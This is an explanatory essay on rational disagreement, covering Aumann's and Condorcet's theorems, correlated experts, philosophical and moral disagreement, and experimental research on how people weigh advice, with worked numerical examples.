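For example, someone rolls a fair die, and Alice and Bob want to know whether it shows either a 2 or a 3. Alice learns whether the number is 1–2, 3–4 or 5–6. Bob learns whether it is 1–3 or 4–6. Each knows what kind of information the other has. The die shows a 1.

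1. Alice knows that it shows a 1 or a 2, so she announces a credence of 1/2.
2. Bob knows that it shows a 1, 2 or 3, so he announces 2/3.
3. Alice announces 1/2 again. If the die had shown a 3, she would have known at first that it was a 3 or a 4. Bob's answer would have ruled out the 4, and she would now be certain.
4. Bob can therefore rule out the 3, and he moves to 1/2.

Bob moves all the way to Alice's credence, although she has only repeated herself. They now both have a credence of 1/2 in something false, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that people will meet in the middle or that they will be right.

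*Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Leifer and Duarte, 2022) gives a short proof of the theorem. If Alice and Bob have the same priors and their credences in a claim are common knowledge, Alice's credence must have the same value, a, in every situation that their common knowledge leaves open. The probability of the claim given their common knowledge is an average of her credences across those situations, so it is also a. The same argument shows that this probability equals Bob's credence, b. Because they share priors, it is the same probability in both cases, so a = b.

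*The Complexity of Agreement* proves that two people need to exchange only on the order of 1/ε² bits to be very likely to agree within a margin ε, however much each of them knows. For a margin of 0.1, that is on the order of 100 bits. Aaronson had suspected that real people fail to agree only because they don't have enough time to talk, but this result counts against that explanation.

Aaronson also shows how much this differs from real conversation. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will build a useful quantum computer by 2050, and Alice thinks the chance is 90 per cent. If they meet Aumann's assumptions, Alice should expect Bob's new estimate to be 90 per cent on average once she has told him hers, but hardly anyone expects to be that persuasive.

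Real people violate the theorem's assumptions in many ways. They argue for sport, distort evidence and doubt each other's honesty. But the most important assumption is that they have the same priors, because priors include opinions about how to weigh evidence and interpret ambiguous claims. If two historians have read the same documents and still disagree about Truman's motives, either they had different priors or at least one of them has reasoned badly. The theorem doesn't apply in either case, so it can't settle the usual cases of peer disagreement, as Kelly argued.

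Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson have asked what could justify different priors. If you trace the difference back past your education and upbringing, you might arrive at your genes. It is unsettling to think that you would hold the opposite opinion if you had different genes. This may be a good reason for humility, but it is a separate argument, because the theorem doesn't cover what people with different priors should do.

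### How independent judges add up

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, is a much older result about votes. It applies to a group whose members each have the same chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If that chance is above one half and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

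Suppose three judges are each right 70 per cent of the time, independently of one another. All three are right in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, of cases. Exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 44 per cent. So the majority is right about 78 per cent of the time. With eleven such judges, it is right about 92 per cent of the time. But if each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right about 35 per cent of the time, and consulting more judges makes the majority less reliable.

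Easwaran and colleagues explain that, once you know how the judges voted, only the margin of votes matters. Each vote for a claim multiplies the odds by the same amount, and each vote against divides them by that amount. If the judges are each right 80 per cent of the time, a vote of 10 to 0 is exactly as strong as a vote of 1,010 to 1,000, and both give odds of about a million to one.

Most people find the second vote far less convincing, and in practice they are right. If 2,010 independent judges were each right 80 per cent of the time, about 1,600 of them should have voted the same way. A nearly even split is overwhelming evidence that the judges were less reliable than you thought, or that something misled many of them at once.

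### Correlated experts

Experts who had the same teachers or rely on the same data often make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of r, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when they are identical, a standard formula in statistics gives the number of independent experts who would be worth as much as n correlated ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.3, 100 experts are equivalent to 100/30.7, or about three, independent experts. The formula applies to the average of several numerical estimates. Suppose 100 equally good experts estimate a temperature, and each is typically wrong by 10 degrees. If their errors are independent, their average will typically be wrong by about 1 degree. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average will typically be wrong by about 5.5 degrees. Adding a million more experts would barely help,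 because the effective number can never be more than 1/r, which here is about 3.3.

The correlation therefore matters much more than the number of experts once the group is large. At a correlation of 0.1, the same 100 experts are worth about nine independent ones, and at 0.01 they are worth about 50. Counting experts is usually much easier than estimating how closely their errors are related.

Correlation also makes majority votes less reliable. Suppose our three judges, each right 70 per cent of the time, all copy the same newspaper in half of their cases and judge independently in the rest. When they copy, the majority is right only as often as the newspaper. If the newspaper is also right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 74 per cent of the time overall, compared with 78 per cent if they always judged independently.

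Easwaran and colleagues suggest accounting for correlation by raising each person's odds to a power before multiplying them. If you think five peers are worth three independent ones, you use a power of 3/5 for each. If all five have a credence of 0.7, the combined credence is about 0.93, compared with 0.99 if you treat them as independent. Geometric pooling is the special case in which the powers add up to 1, so the whole group counts as one person.

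The effective number of experts also gives a rough idea of how confident a consensus should make you. If 100 experts each have a credence of 0.7 and you treat them as independent, the combined odds are more than 10^36 to 1. If their effective number is only about three, because their opinions are correlated, the combined credence is about 0.94. This consensus should make you more confident than one expert would, but far less confident than 100 independent experts would.

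### Whether followers add anything

Philosophers disagree about whether an opinion that someone got from another person counts as additional evidence. Alvin Goldman considers a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. If the followers would have agreed with the guru whether he was right or wrong, their agreement is no further evidence that he is right, even if there are a thousand of them.

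Lackey objects that people who depend on someone else's opinion are rarely so passive. They may check it against what else they know and reject it if it seems wrong. She concludes that the number of people who hold an opinion can matter even when they all got it from one source.

Goldman's condition and Lackey's objection are compatible, because what matters is how much more likely the follower is to agree when the guru is right. Suppose the guru is right 80 per cent of the time:

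| Second person | Agrees if the guru is right | Agrees if he is wrong | Chance he is right, given agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind follower | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Follower who checks a little | 95% | 70% | 84% |
| Independent judge | 80% | 20% | 94% |

Lackey is right that most followers' opinions provide some evidence. But if followers fail to notice most of the guru's mistakes, each one's opinion provides much less evidence than an independent judge's. They also tend to miss the same mistakes, so a hundred followers may add little more evidence than the first few.

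Zach Barnett proposes asking how much agreement you should have expected before you heard people's opinions. If you could be certain that twenty people would reach the same conclusion, he argues, their shared opinion is no stronger evidence than one person's. That seems right, because people who were certain to agree would have agreed even if they were wrong. But if you were less than certain, you also need to know why you expected them to agree. Two independent judges who are each right 99 per cent of the time will agree about 98 per cent of the time. Their agreement is very predictable, but it still cuts the chance of error from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

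Disagreement from someone you expected to agree can be especially informative. In the table, the follower who checks a little rejects 5 per cent of the guru's correct claims and 30 per cent of his mistaken ones. If she agrees with him, your confidence that he is right should rise only from 80 to 84 per cent, but if she disagrees, it should fall to 40 per cent.

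## Disagreements in philosophy, morality and religion

People who have spent their lives on whether we have free will, whether abortion is wrong or whether God exists still disagree, and nothing can settle these questions the way a calculator can settle an argument about a restaurant bill. If one friend's different answer should make you doubt your arithmetic, it is hard to see how you could be confident about free will.

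In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances and Matheson describe the beliefs that they think disagreement threatens most. You know the following about the question:

- The debate has gone on for a very long time.
- A great many people have taken part.
- They are very intelligent.
- They are your peers or superiors on this question.
- They have worked hard on it.
- They have had conditions as good as anyone could ask for.
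- They still haven't come close to agreeing.
- Those on your side are not, as a group, noticeably better placed than the rest.

If you know all this, you can't honestly think your opponents are stupid, biased or missing crucial evidence. According to disagreement scepticism, your belief therefore doesn't amount to knowledge and you should give it up, however reasonable it was before you learned of the controversy.

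This conclusion doesn't depend on the equal weight view. Lackey's view does little to avoid it, because few controversial beliefs are nearly as well justified as 2+2=4. Self-trust might justify keeping your belief when one peer disagrees, but it helps much less when most experts do. Only the right-reasons view clearly avoids the conclusion.

Disagreement scepticism is also limited to questions that are currently controversial. You can go on believing that your parents love you, for example, because no large group of experts denies it. A question can stop being controversial, as the shape of the Earth did.

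### How divided philosophers are

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a survey from late 2020. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, most of them in English-speaking countries, 1,785 completed it. The table shows the percentage of respondents who accepted or leaned towards each answer, excluding those who skipped the question or didn't know the subject well enough. Respondents could also give other answers or choose more than one.

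| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do abstract objects, such as numbers, exist? | Yes 38%, no 42% |
| Do we have free will? | Yes, and it is compatible with determinism 59%; yes, but it isn't compatible with determinism 19%; no 11% |
| Does God exist? | Yes 19%, no 67% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes 52%, no 32% |
| Are there objective moral truths? | Yes 62%, no 26% |
| Which theory of ethics is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology (based on duties) 32%, consequentialism (based on outcomes) 31% |

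Whichever theory of ethics is right, at least 63 per cent of the respondents didn't choose it. So if all you know about a philosopher is that she holds one of these theories, you should think she is probably wrong. If you hold one yourself, you need some reason to think you are an exception.

Only 23 per cent of the philosophers invited completed the survey, and they may not be typical, but a modest bias could hardly hide a consensus about numbers or ethics. Even where most respondents agreed, Bourget and Chalmers don't claim that the popular answer is likely to be true, because it isn't clear that philosophers tend to converge on the truth.

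Oppy argues that suspending judgment on everything controversial would mean giving up too many true beliefs. If twenty judges are each right in 95 per cent of cases, and each gets a different 5 per cent wrong, then one of them is wrong in every case. A judge who suspends judgment whenever another disagrees will therefore do so every time, and will reach no correct verdicts as well as no mistaken ones. Oppy thinks the judge might do better to stick to their own verdicts.

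Suppose twenty judges always split 19 to 1, and the majority is always right. This case is a good objection to suspending judgment whenever any peer disagrees, but the equal weight view recommends siding with the nineteen. Philosophers are much more evenly divided over abstract objects, so siding with the majority there gives you far less reason for confidence.

### Disagreements that argument may not settle

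In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, first published in 1985, Fogelin (2005) argues that people can argue productively only if they share many beliefs and preferences, and also some way of settling disagreements. If we disagree about how many triples a baseball player hit last year, we can look it up, because we both trust the record book. In a deep disagreement, people disagree about basic principles, including what counts as evidence for what. Fogelin thinks no argument can resolve such a disagreement, because the conditions for arguing are missing.

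Fogelin distinguishes deep disagreements from heated ones and from those that persist because someone is stubborn. In the abortion debate, for example, the two sides can agree about when a fetus's heart starts beating, when it could survive outside the womb, and even that human life is sacred. They may still disagree about whether a fetus has the moral status of a person. Fogelin doubts that they can settle this by arguing about their underlying principles, because each principle belongs to a whole system of beliefs and ways of living, such as a religious tradition, whose parts support one another.

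Fogelin took this idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared some beliefs to the hinges on which our doubts turn. Duncan Pritchard develops the comparison. To investigate anything in history, for example, you have to take for granted that the Earth existed long before you were born. On this account, such a commitment isn't based on evidence, so evidence can't directly dislodge it. Michael Lynch focuses instead on basic principles about how to find things out. If one person relies on rocks and fossils to date the Earth and another relies on scripture, neither may be able to defend their method without using it.

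Lugg pointed out that people on opposite sides of the abortion debate do argue, sometimes very well, and that they share many beliefs. Their shared beliefs just aren't enough to settle the question. This makes abortion a doubtful example of what Fogelin had in mind. A better example may be one of Wittgenstein's cases, in which someone consults an oracle instead of a physicist.

Feldman argues in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking* that even deep disagreements have a rational resolution. Suppose you and I disagree about who won baseball's 1955 World Series, and we find two equally trustworthy encyclopedias that contradict each other. We should both suspend judgment until we learn more. We won't have found out who won, but we will no longer disagree. The same applies to a basic principle. Our evidence either supports it, counts against it, or does neither, and in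 each case there is an attitude we should both take.

Someone might object that people with different principles can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Feldman answers that they can discuss those principles too, and should suspend judgment about them if they find no reason to prefer either side's. Matheson similarly argues that a reason can determine what you should believe even if you don't recognise it as one. For example, a man who trusts only his oracle may have good reason to believe a physicist, even if no one could persuade him.

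Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, says Fogelin may mean either that basic principles are by nature beyond rational argument or that argument fails when people have too little common ground. Feldman answers the first claim well, since arguments do sometimes change people's minds about basic principles. But telling two people that they should both suspend judgment doesn't give either of them an argument that the other will accept. Godden, in *Wittgenstein and the logic of deep disagreement*, suggests that reason can still help in such cases through what he calls rational persuasion.

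In *Deep Disagreements and Rational Resolution* (2021), Matheson shows that the equal weight view implies that peers can rationally resolve a deep disagreement. But Klemens Kappel has discussed whether people who disagree so deeply can be peers at all. To decide whether someone is your peer, you have to know what makes a person a good judge of the question, which is part of what you disagree about. Chris Ranalli and Thirza Lagewaard, among others, consider the weaker possibility that the two people may be peers but can't rationally recognise each other as such. If so, it is hard to see how the equal weight view could require them to compromise, since it depends on whom you have reason to count as a peer.

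### How shared evidence can drive people apart

Two people can both apply Bayes' theorem correctly to the same evidence and still disagree, because they started with different priors. Suppose they study a well-documented case in which a patient suddenly recovered after prayer. Both think the recovery was ten times as likely if God answers prayers as if he doesn't. One began with a credence of 0.5 that God answers prayers, the other with 0.01. They should now have credences of about 0.91 and 0.09. They agree about how strong the evidence is, but the gap between their credences has grown from 0.49 to 0.82.

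More evidence would eventually bring their views together, because they agree about the likelihoods, meaning how probable the evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false. After four independent cases like this one, both should be at least 99 per cent confident.

If two people disagree about how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, more evidence can widen their disagreement. Suppose they start with a credence of 0.5 that a vaccine is safe, and a government agency then reports that it is. One trusts the agency and thinks the report is four times as likely if the vaccine is safe. The other believes that the agency mostly issues reassurances when it has something to hide, so she thinks the report is twice as likely if the vaccine is dangerous. Their credences move to 0.8 and 0.33. After three such reports, if they treat each as independent, their credences will be about 0.98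 and 0.11.

This simple model of a deep disagreement about whom to trust explains why the two people continue to disagree, but it doesn't show that they are entitled to. As Oppy notes, our different starting points give me no reason to think that mine is better than yours.

### Ann and Beth

Elga defends the equal weight view against critics who call it spineless because it seems to require suspending judgment on every controversial question. He replies that you must give equal weight only to people you count as peers, and that in political and moral disputes, you often don't count your opponents as peers, since someone who disagrees with you can count as an unreliable source.

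Adam Elga gives the example of Ann and Beth, two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these things. So even if Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be the mistaken one if they disagree about it. Ann may think Beth is as clever and well informed as she is, but she doesn't count Beth as a peer on this question.

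Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.8 that abortion is permissible. She thinks Beth is right about only a quarter of questions like this, and that their errors are independent. When she learns that Beth disagrees, her credence should rise to about 0.92. If Beth thinks the same about Ann, she should become just as confident of the opposite.

This looks like a policy of listening only to people who already agree with you. Elga answers that you should still listen to your opponents' arguments with an open mind. He adds that the view often requires you to revise your opinion when you disagree with someone whose outlook differs only slightly from yours. He accepts that you will usually defer most to people who think like you. This is a fair defence for friends whose views differ slightly, but it gives Ann and Beth no reason to be less sure of themselves.

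A stronger objection is that Ann has no right to assume that she is correct about souls and rights, since Beth disputes those as well. Perhaps she should treat all these issues as one question, set aside her views on it, and then ask whether she or Beth is more likely to be right. Elga replies that this question has no answer, because Ann would have to set aside so much of her moral outlook that she would have no definite opinion left about Beth's judgment. She may know that Beth is good at mathematics, but whether that makes someone a better judge of ethics is itself partly an ethical question.

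If Elga is right, the equal weight view doesn't require Ann to suspend judgment about the cluster, but it doesn't support her confidence either. To keep her beliefs, she needs some default trust in her own thinking, like the trust that lets you ignore the man in the foil hat.

Elga also admits that if Ann and Beth disagreed only about abortion and a few related issues, Ann would have to give Beth's opinion significant weight. Many philosophical disputes seem closer to this case. Two philosophers who disagree about whether numbers exist may agree about logic, science and nearly everything else, so Elga's reply protects political convictions better than it protects views about numbers.

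### Moral knowledge

Sarah McGrath argues that many of our moral beliefs are controversial and therefore don't amount to knowledge. In *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, Sherman summarises her position as the claim that we have no reason to think we are less likely to be wrong about controversial moral questions than the people who disagree with us. You can check a weather forecaster's record against the weather, but you can't check someone's moral judgments without relying on your own moral views.

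In *McGrath on Moral Knowledge* (2011), King objects that McGrath doesn't adequately support her key premise and that the premise is probably false. McGrath concedes that it may not always have been true but maintains that it is now. Sherman thinks that people who favour marriage equality and gender equality can already reject the premise on those issues.

Fakhri argues that an independent check is too strict a requirement for knowledge. Not long ago, many people thought slavery was permissible. If widespread disagreement and the lack of an independent check were enough to rule out knowledge, we wouldn't know that slavery is wrong. Fakhri thinks we have much better reason to believe that we know this than that we need an independent check.

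Most people will agree with him about slavery, but the example may not refute the requirement. Many defenders of slavery profited from it, and we know from other areas that people judge badly when their own interests are at stake. That gives us a reason to discount their opinion without assuming that slavery is wrong. Such a reason is harder to find in a dispute like the one about eating meat. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, 48 per cent of philosophers thought eating meat was permissible in ordinary circumstances, while about 45 per cent favoured vegetarianism or veganism. Meat-eaters have an interest in the answer, but that hardly explains the whole disagreement.

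It matters why people disagree. Folke Tersman calls a moral disagreement radical if it would persist even in ideal conditions for inquiry (*Moral Disagreement*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021, revised March 2026). Many moral disagreements may not be radical. For example, people may disagree about the death penalty because they disagree about whether it deters crime. Other disagreements may be due to self-interest, prejudice or a lack of reflection.

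A possible example of radical disagreement comes from the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who studied violence among white Americans. They attributed higher rates of some kinds of violence in the South to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to small insults, and traced that culture to settlers from herding societies, where a violent reputation helped protect a man's cattle. John Doris and his colleagues argue that better information wouldn't remove this moral difference. Critics reply that more systematic reflection might remove it. Tersman thinks it is too early to say with confidence how much moral disagreement is radical, partly because philosophers disagree about what counts as a shortcoming in moral thinking.

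Derek Parfit saw reason for optimism because people have pursued secular ethics for a relatively short time. If he is right, moral questions may not meet Frances and Matheson's conditions of a very long debate in excellent circumstances. But this only makes future agreement more likely, and doesn't give either side a reason to think its current view is right.

Disagreement may also matter less if moral convictions are partly desires. As Oppy points out, your wanting something different gives me no reason to give up what I want. He thinks this could apply to some political disputes, but not to the question of whether there are supernatural beings, which is purely factual.

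### Religious insight

Plantinga, like van Inwagen, appeals to insight to defend holding firm. He adds that if Christianity is true, God has probably given people a way to know it, so Christians may well be better placed than their critics to judge its truth. This is plausible, but a Muslim could say the same about Islam. Neither can use the argument to show that they are better placed without assuming that their own religion is true.

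John Pittard has developed a more careful defence of insight. He thinks that grasping why a claim is plausible can justify you in trusting your judgment, even if you have no neutral reason to think you are more reliable than those who disagree. He also thinks that some religious insights may depend on emotional experience. For example, you might need to feel awe to appreciate that something is sacred. This helps explain how one of two equally intelligent people could have an insight the other lacks. But it doesn't help a believer tell real insight from a strong feeling of conviction, and her opponent may have the same feeling about the opposite view. Pittard's defence is persuasive only if you already reject Independence, as Kelly does.

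Oppy says that his reasons for thinking he is right and his peer is wrong are simply his reasons for his own view. He doesn't think believers or atheists need special insight. He agrees that you should lose confidence when a peer disagrees with you about a restaurant bill, but thinks religious disputes are different because people start from different assumptions, have forgotten much of their evidence, can't fully explain their reasons, and disagree about many related matters. They also knew about the disagreement before they formed most of their views.

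These differences make it hard to identify your peers in religion, which weakens the case for splitting the difference. But they don't show that either side is likely to be right.

### Defending a view you don't believe

Disagreement scepticism is about what to believe, not which views to develop or defend. A philosopher could endorse the view that numbers don't exist, accept it for the purposes of inquiry, speculate that it is true, or regard it only as defensible. But if it is wrong to assert what you don't know, as some philosophers think, she shouldn't flatly state that numbers don't exist. She would have to say something more cautious, such as that she is defending this view.

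Mark Walker argues that philosophers would be more accurate if they disbelieved philosophical claims rather than suspending judgment about them. This makes most sense when there are many rival theories. If exactly one of five theories is true and you have no reason to favour any of them, you should have a credence of 0.2 in each, and you will be right about four of them if you disbelieve all five. Disbelief makes much less sense for a yes-or-no question such as whether numbers exist, because if you disbelieve both answers, you are bound to be wrong about one.

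## Whether yielding or holding firm makes people and research groups more accurate

If conciliationism is good advice, people who move their opinions towards those of equally reliable judges should end up closer to the truth. Psychologists can test this with questions that have known answers, such as the dates of historical events. It is harder to test for research groups, which may gain from having members who hold firm.

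### How far people move

In the standard experiment, you estimate something, see another person's estimate, and may then change your own. For example, in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events. For each event, a computer then showed them an estimate picked at random from 50 that other students had given, and asked them to answer again. They never saw the right answers, but they earned a bonus for each final estimate that was more accurate than average.

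The usual measure of how far someone moves is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose you guess that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, another student says 1830, and you change your answer to 1885. You have moved 20 of the 75 years between the two guesses, so you gave the other student's guess a weight of about 0.27. Splitting the difference would be a weight of 0.5.

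The average weight in Yaniv's experiment was also 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students gave advice an average weight below 0.5, even though the advisers' estimates were off by about 50 years on average and the students' own first estimates by 56. Psychologists call this tendency to favor one's own opinion over advice egocentric discounting. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, had found it in earlier experiments, which also suggested that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

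Most later experiments have found the same tendency, though often a weaker one. Across 129 samples with more than 17,000 participants, the average weight given to advice is 0.39. It is 0.48 when experimenters present the adviser as especially good and about 0.38 when they say nothing about the adviser's quality. The true figures may be a little lower, because some studies that found low weights seem never to have been published.

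### What discounting costs

Yaniv's students cut their average error from 56 years to 45 by moving only a little toward the advice. Giving the advice 0.17 more weight every time would have raised its average weight to the best level, but would have lowered their error only to about 43. Yaniv concludes that considering a second opinion at all matters more than giving it exactly the right weight.

Statistics helps to explain this. If two people are equally accurate and neither tends to guess too high or too low, someone who always moves 27 per cent of the way towards the other's estimate gets 79 per cent of the reduction in squared error that they would get by splitting the difference, as the equal weight view recommends.

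But few people move by the same amount each time. In Yaniv's experiment, 58 per cent of the weights people gave to the adviser's estimate were 0.3 or less, 22 per cent were 0.7 or more, and only 20 per cent were in between. In 2009, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick argued that people often choose between the two estimates instead of averaging them. An average weight of 0.3 could come from someone who keeps their own answer seven times out of ten and adopts the adviser's the other three. If the two are equally accurate and the person can't tell who is right on a given question, choosing this way makes them no more accurate on average than always keeping their own answer.

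Averaging does better because the two errors often partly cancel. The Suez Canal opened in 1869, so guesses of 1905 and 1830 are off by 36 and 39 years, but their average is off by less than two. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) describes estimates that fall on opposite sides of the truth as bracketing it. If the adviser had guessed 1945 instead of 1830, the average would have been off by 56 years, the same as the average error from picking one of the two guesses at random.

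Soll and Larrick found that most of their participants would have been more accurate if they had always averaged. Choosing one estimate works better when one person is much more accurate and you can tell who it is. If two people's errors are independent and neither has a consistent bias, the average is more accurate than the better judge unless the other's typical error is more than about 1.7 times as large. This weakens the objection that real people are hardly ever exact peers, because averaging can improve accuracy even when they aren't.

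Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) model how people respond to advice in two stages. People first decide whether to keep their answer, adopt the advice or compromise, and those who compromise then decide how far to move. When researchers applied a model of this kind to more than 100,000 judgments from 49 experiments, compromise was the most common response overall, but in some experiments people kept their answer more often than they compromised. People seldom adopted the advice completely.

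The task seems to matter too. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports that participants averaged extensively when they repeated the same kind of colour judgment. In most advice experiments, people answer a series of unrelated questions, often without feedback. When people get feedback, they can learn whom to trust. In one experiment from *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, advice raised accuracy from 42 to 51 per cent on average, and by 16 percentage points when the adviser was better than the participant. Participants still gained less than an ideal Bayesian would have.

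These results favour yielding over holding firm, at least on factual questions where the other person is about as reliable as you. Most of the benefit comes well before you have moved halfway towards their view, so the results don't show that you must move exactly halfway.

### Why people discount advice

Yaniv attributes this to people knowing their own reasons but not their adviser's, which makes their own answers seem better supported. As this explanation predicts, students who knew more gave advice less weight (0.20) than those who knew less (0.33). But the better-informed half were off by 46 years on average, hardly better than the advisers' 50, so they had little reason to favour their own answers so heavily. The less-informed half were off by 66 years and should have moved more than halfway towards the advice.

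In another experiment, Yaniv had the computer make up the advice by moving each student's own answer up or down by 15 to 75 years. The students still gave the advice a weight of about 0.3, but their accuracy hardly improved. This suggests that the gains in the first experiment came from what the advisers knew, not just from having a second chance to think.

Lack of access to other people's reasons doesn't fully explain why people discount advice. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* reports an experiment in which participants usually averaged two other people's estimates, but often ignored advice when one of the estimates was their own, even though they had the same feedback about past accuracy in both cases. Neither access to reasons nor a belief in their own superiority adequately explained the difference. Matheson argued that you should treat a dispute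 of your own as you would treat one between strangers, which many people fail to do.

People also pay too little attention to how many others hold an opinion. According to Yaniv et al. (2012), participants give other people's opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. Yet most people would agree that it is irrational to stick to $43 when 17 people who are excellent at arithmetic say $45.

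On moral and political questions, people often decide that their opponents are biased. The psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward called the underlying attitude naive realism, the assumption that you see things as they are and that any reasonable person with the same information will agree with you. If someone who has the information still disagrees, you conclude that they are irrational or biased. In experiments published in 2008, Kathleen Kennedy and Emily Pronin found that people tend to see those who disagree with them as biased, and that seeing them this way leads people to respond in ways that escalate the conflict.

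Independence forbids you to infer bias from the disagreement alone. You need some other sign of it, such as a financial interest.

### When discounting makes sense

Discounting may be more sensible outside the laboratory. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* points out that the people in these experiments also live in a world where being too trusting can do them serious harm. *Decision-making for a social world* makes a similar evolutionary argument, that other people may try to mislead you, while you have nothing to gain by misleading yourself. This is a good reason to be wary of a stranger selling a used car, but not to discount a friend whom you know to be honest and as good at sums as you are.

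Discounting an answer that is very far from yours can also make sense. When Yaniv varied the distance, the better-informed students gave nearby advice a weight of 0.33 but distant advice only 0.17. The less-informed students weighted both about equally and cut their error by 27 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the better-informed students. If you know a subject well, a wildly different answer is more likely to be the adviser's mistake, as with the friend who says that each share of the bill is $450.

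Agreement can help you judge an adviser even when nobody tells you the right answers. *Psychology of advisor choice* explains that accurate people agree with one another more often, provided that they judge independently and do better than chance. If you get 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions right, you will agree with an equally good adviser 82 per cent of the time, but with one who gets 60 per cent right only 58 per cent of the time. Frequent disagreement is therefore evidence that your adviser is unreliable, but it is equally good evidence that you are. People seem to neglect the second possibility. Without feedback, they tend to pick advisers who agree with them.

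Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, distinguish between improving your best guess and improving your sense of how far off it might be. People's best guesses would be more accurate if they gave advice more weight, but advice can also make them more overconfident.

### Disagreement in public and in science

Advisers in laboratory studies are mostly anonymous and give no arguments. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) studied about 3,000 discussions on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a badge to anyone who changes their mind. They used a language model to label the strategies in each reply. Replies that conceded a point were the most likely to earn a badge, and showing empathy also helped. Replies that directly challenged the other person's assumptions or changed the subject were less likely to earn one. Replies that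 relied on logic and evidence were also less likely to earn one, though the effect was smaller.

Freeborn and his colleagues suggest that a small concession establishes common ground, which helps the two sides weigh the evidence in the same way. But people may concede more easily when they already nearly agree. The forum also attracts people who are willing to change their minds, and a badge doesn't show that the new opinion is closer to the truth. The study is therefore better evidence about how to persuade people than about when to yield to them.

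In *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement* (2018), Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues asked 3,367 scientists, policy experts, students and graduates how they respond to disagreement. Astrophysicists answered about cosmic rays, and everyone else answered about climate change. The table shows average agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

| Group | Disagreement from equally well-informed people sometimes makes me less confident | An expert who rejects the dominant view usually makes me wonder how well informed they are |
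|---|---|---|
| Astrophysicists | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Climate scientists | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Climate policy experts | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Undergraduates | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Graduates | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Only the astrophysicists leaned towards conciliationism. This doesn't mean that climate scientists are dogmatic in general, since they often meet supposed experts who have no training in their field, and their data are much more conclusive than astrophysicists' data. The graduates were the least willing to lower their confidence, although only the undergraduates had less expertise. Both groups were also much more likely than the climate scientists to think that political ideology and money play an important part in disagreements about climate change.

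In one survey, people who thought that two well-informed experts could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same data were slightly more likely to say that disagreement lowers their confidence. Philosophers usually use this view, called permissivism, to defend holding firm instead. The survey relied on self-reports, though, and only 99 astrophysicists took part. On average, every group agreed that disagreement can be good for a field, and the astrophysicists agreed most strongly.

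### How yielding can hurt a group

Yielding to a peer can make a person more accurate but their group less accurate. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100, and you privately estimate 80 while a friend estimates 120. If you both write down your estimates before talking, their average is 100. But if you speak first and your friend moves halfway towards you, she will say 100. Her answer is now right, but the average of the two stated answers is 90.

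Larger groups have the same problem. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* cites evidence that the average of a crowd's estimates becomes less accurate when people influence one another. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* (2019) finds that social influence sometimes leads to herding, which makes crowds perform worse. Soll calls disagreement "the engine of the wisdom of crowds" in Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*.

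The resulting agreement can also mislead people. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009), in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, argue that people undervalue conflicting independent opinions and put too much trust in a consensus among opinions that aren't independent. They may therefore be more confident in their less accurate judgments.

The obvious remedy is for everyone to record an opinion before hearing anyone else's. Your friend can write down 120 for the group and then privately change her mind to 100. The group still gets her independent estimate, and she loses nothing by yielding.

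### Dividing the work

Research groups have to decide what to work on as well as what to believe. In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a scientific community may do better if its members don't all pursue the most promising approach. He called this the division of cognitive labour.

Suppose ten chemists want to find the structure of a molecule, and all agree that method A is more promising than method B. If all ten use A, they have a 65 per cent chance of success. Five using A would have a 60 per cent chance, and five using B would have a 30 per cent chance. If the chemists split evenly and the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7, or 72 per cent.

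Someone has to choose the less promising method, and Kitcher thought that ambition could motivate them. If the successful chemists share the credit equally, each of ten chemists using A can expect about 6.5 per cent of it. A chemist working alone on B, with a 15 per cent chance of success, can expect about 10 per cent, even if the two methods split the credit when both work. A community of people who want prizes may therefore divide its work better than one whose members all want to choose the method most likely to succeed.

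The chemists don't have to disagree, because the chemist who moves to B can go on believing that A is better. Kitcher's argument is a good reason to have people working on unpopular ideas, but it gives them no reason to be confident in those ideas.

### When sharing less helps

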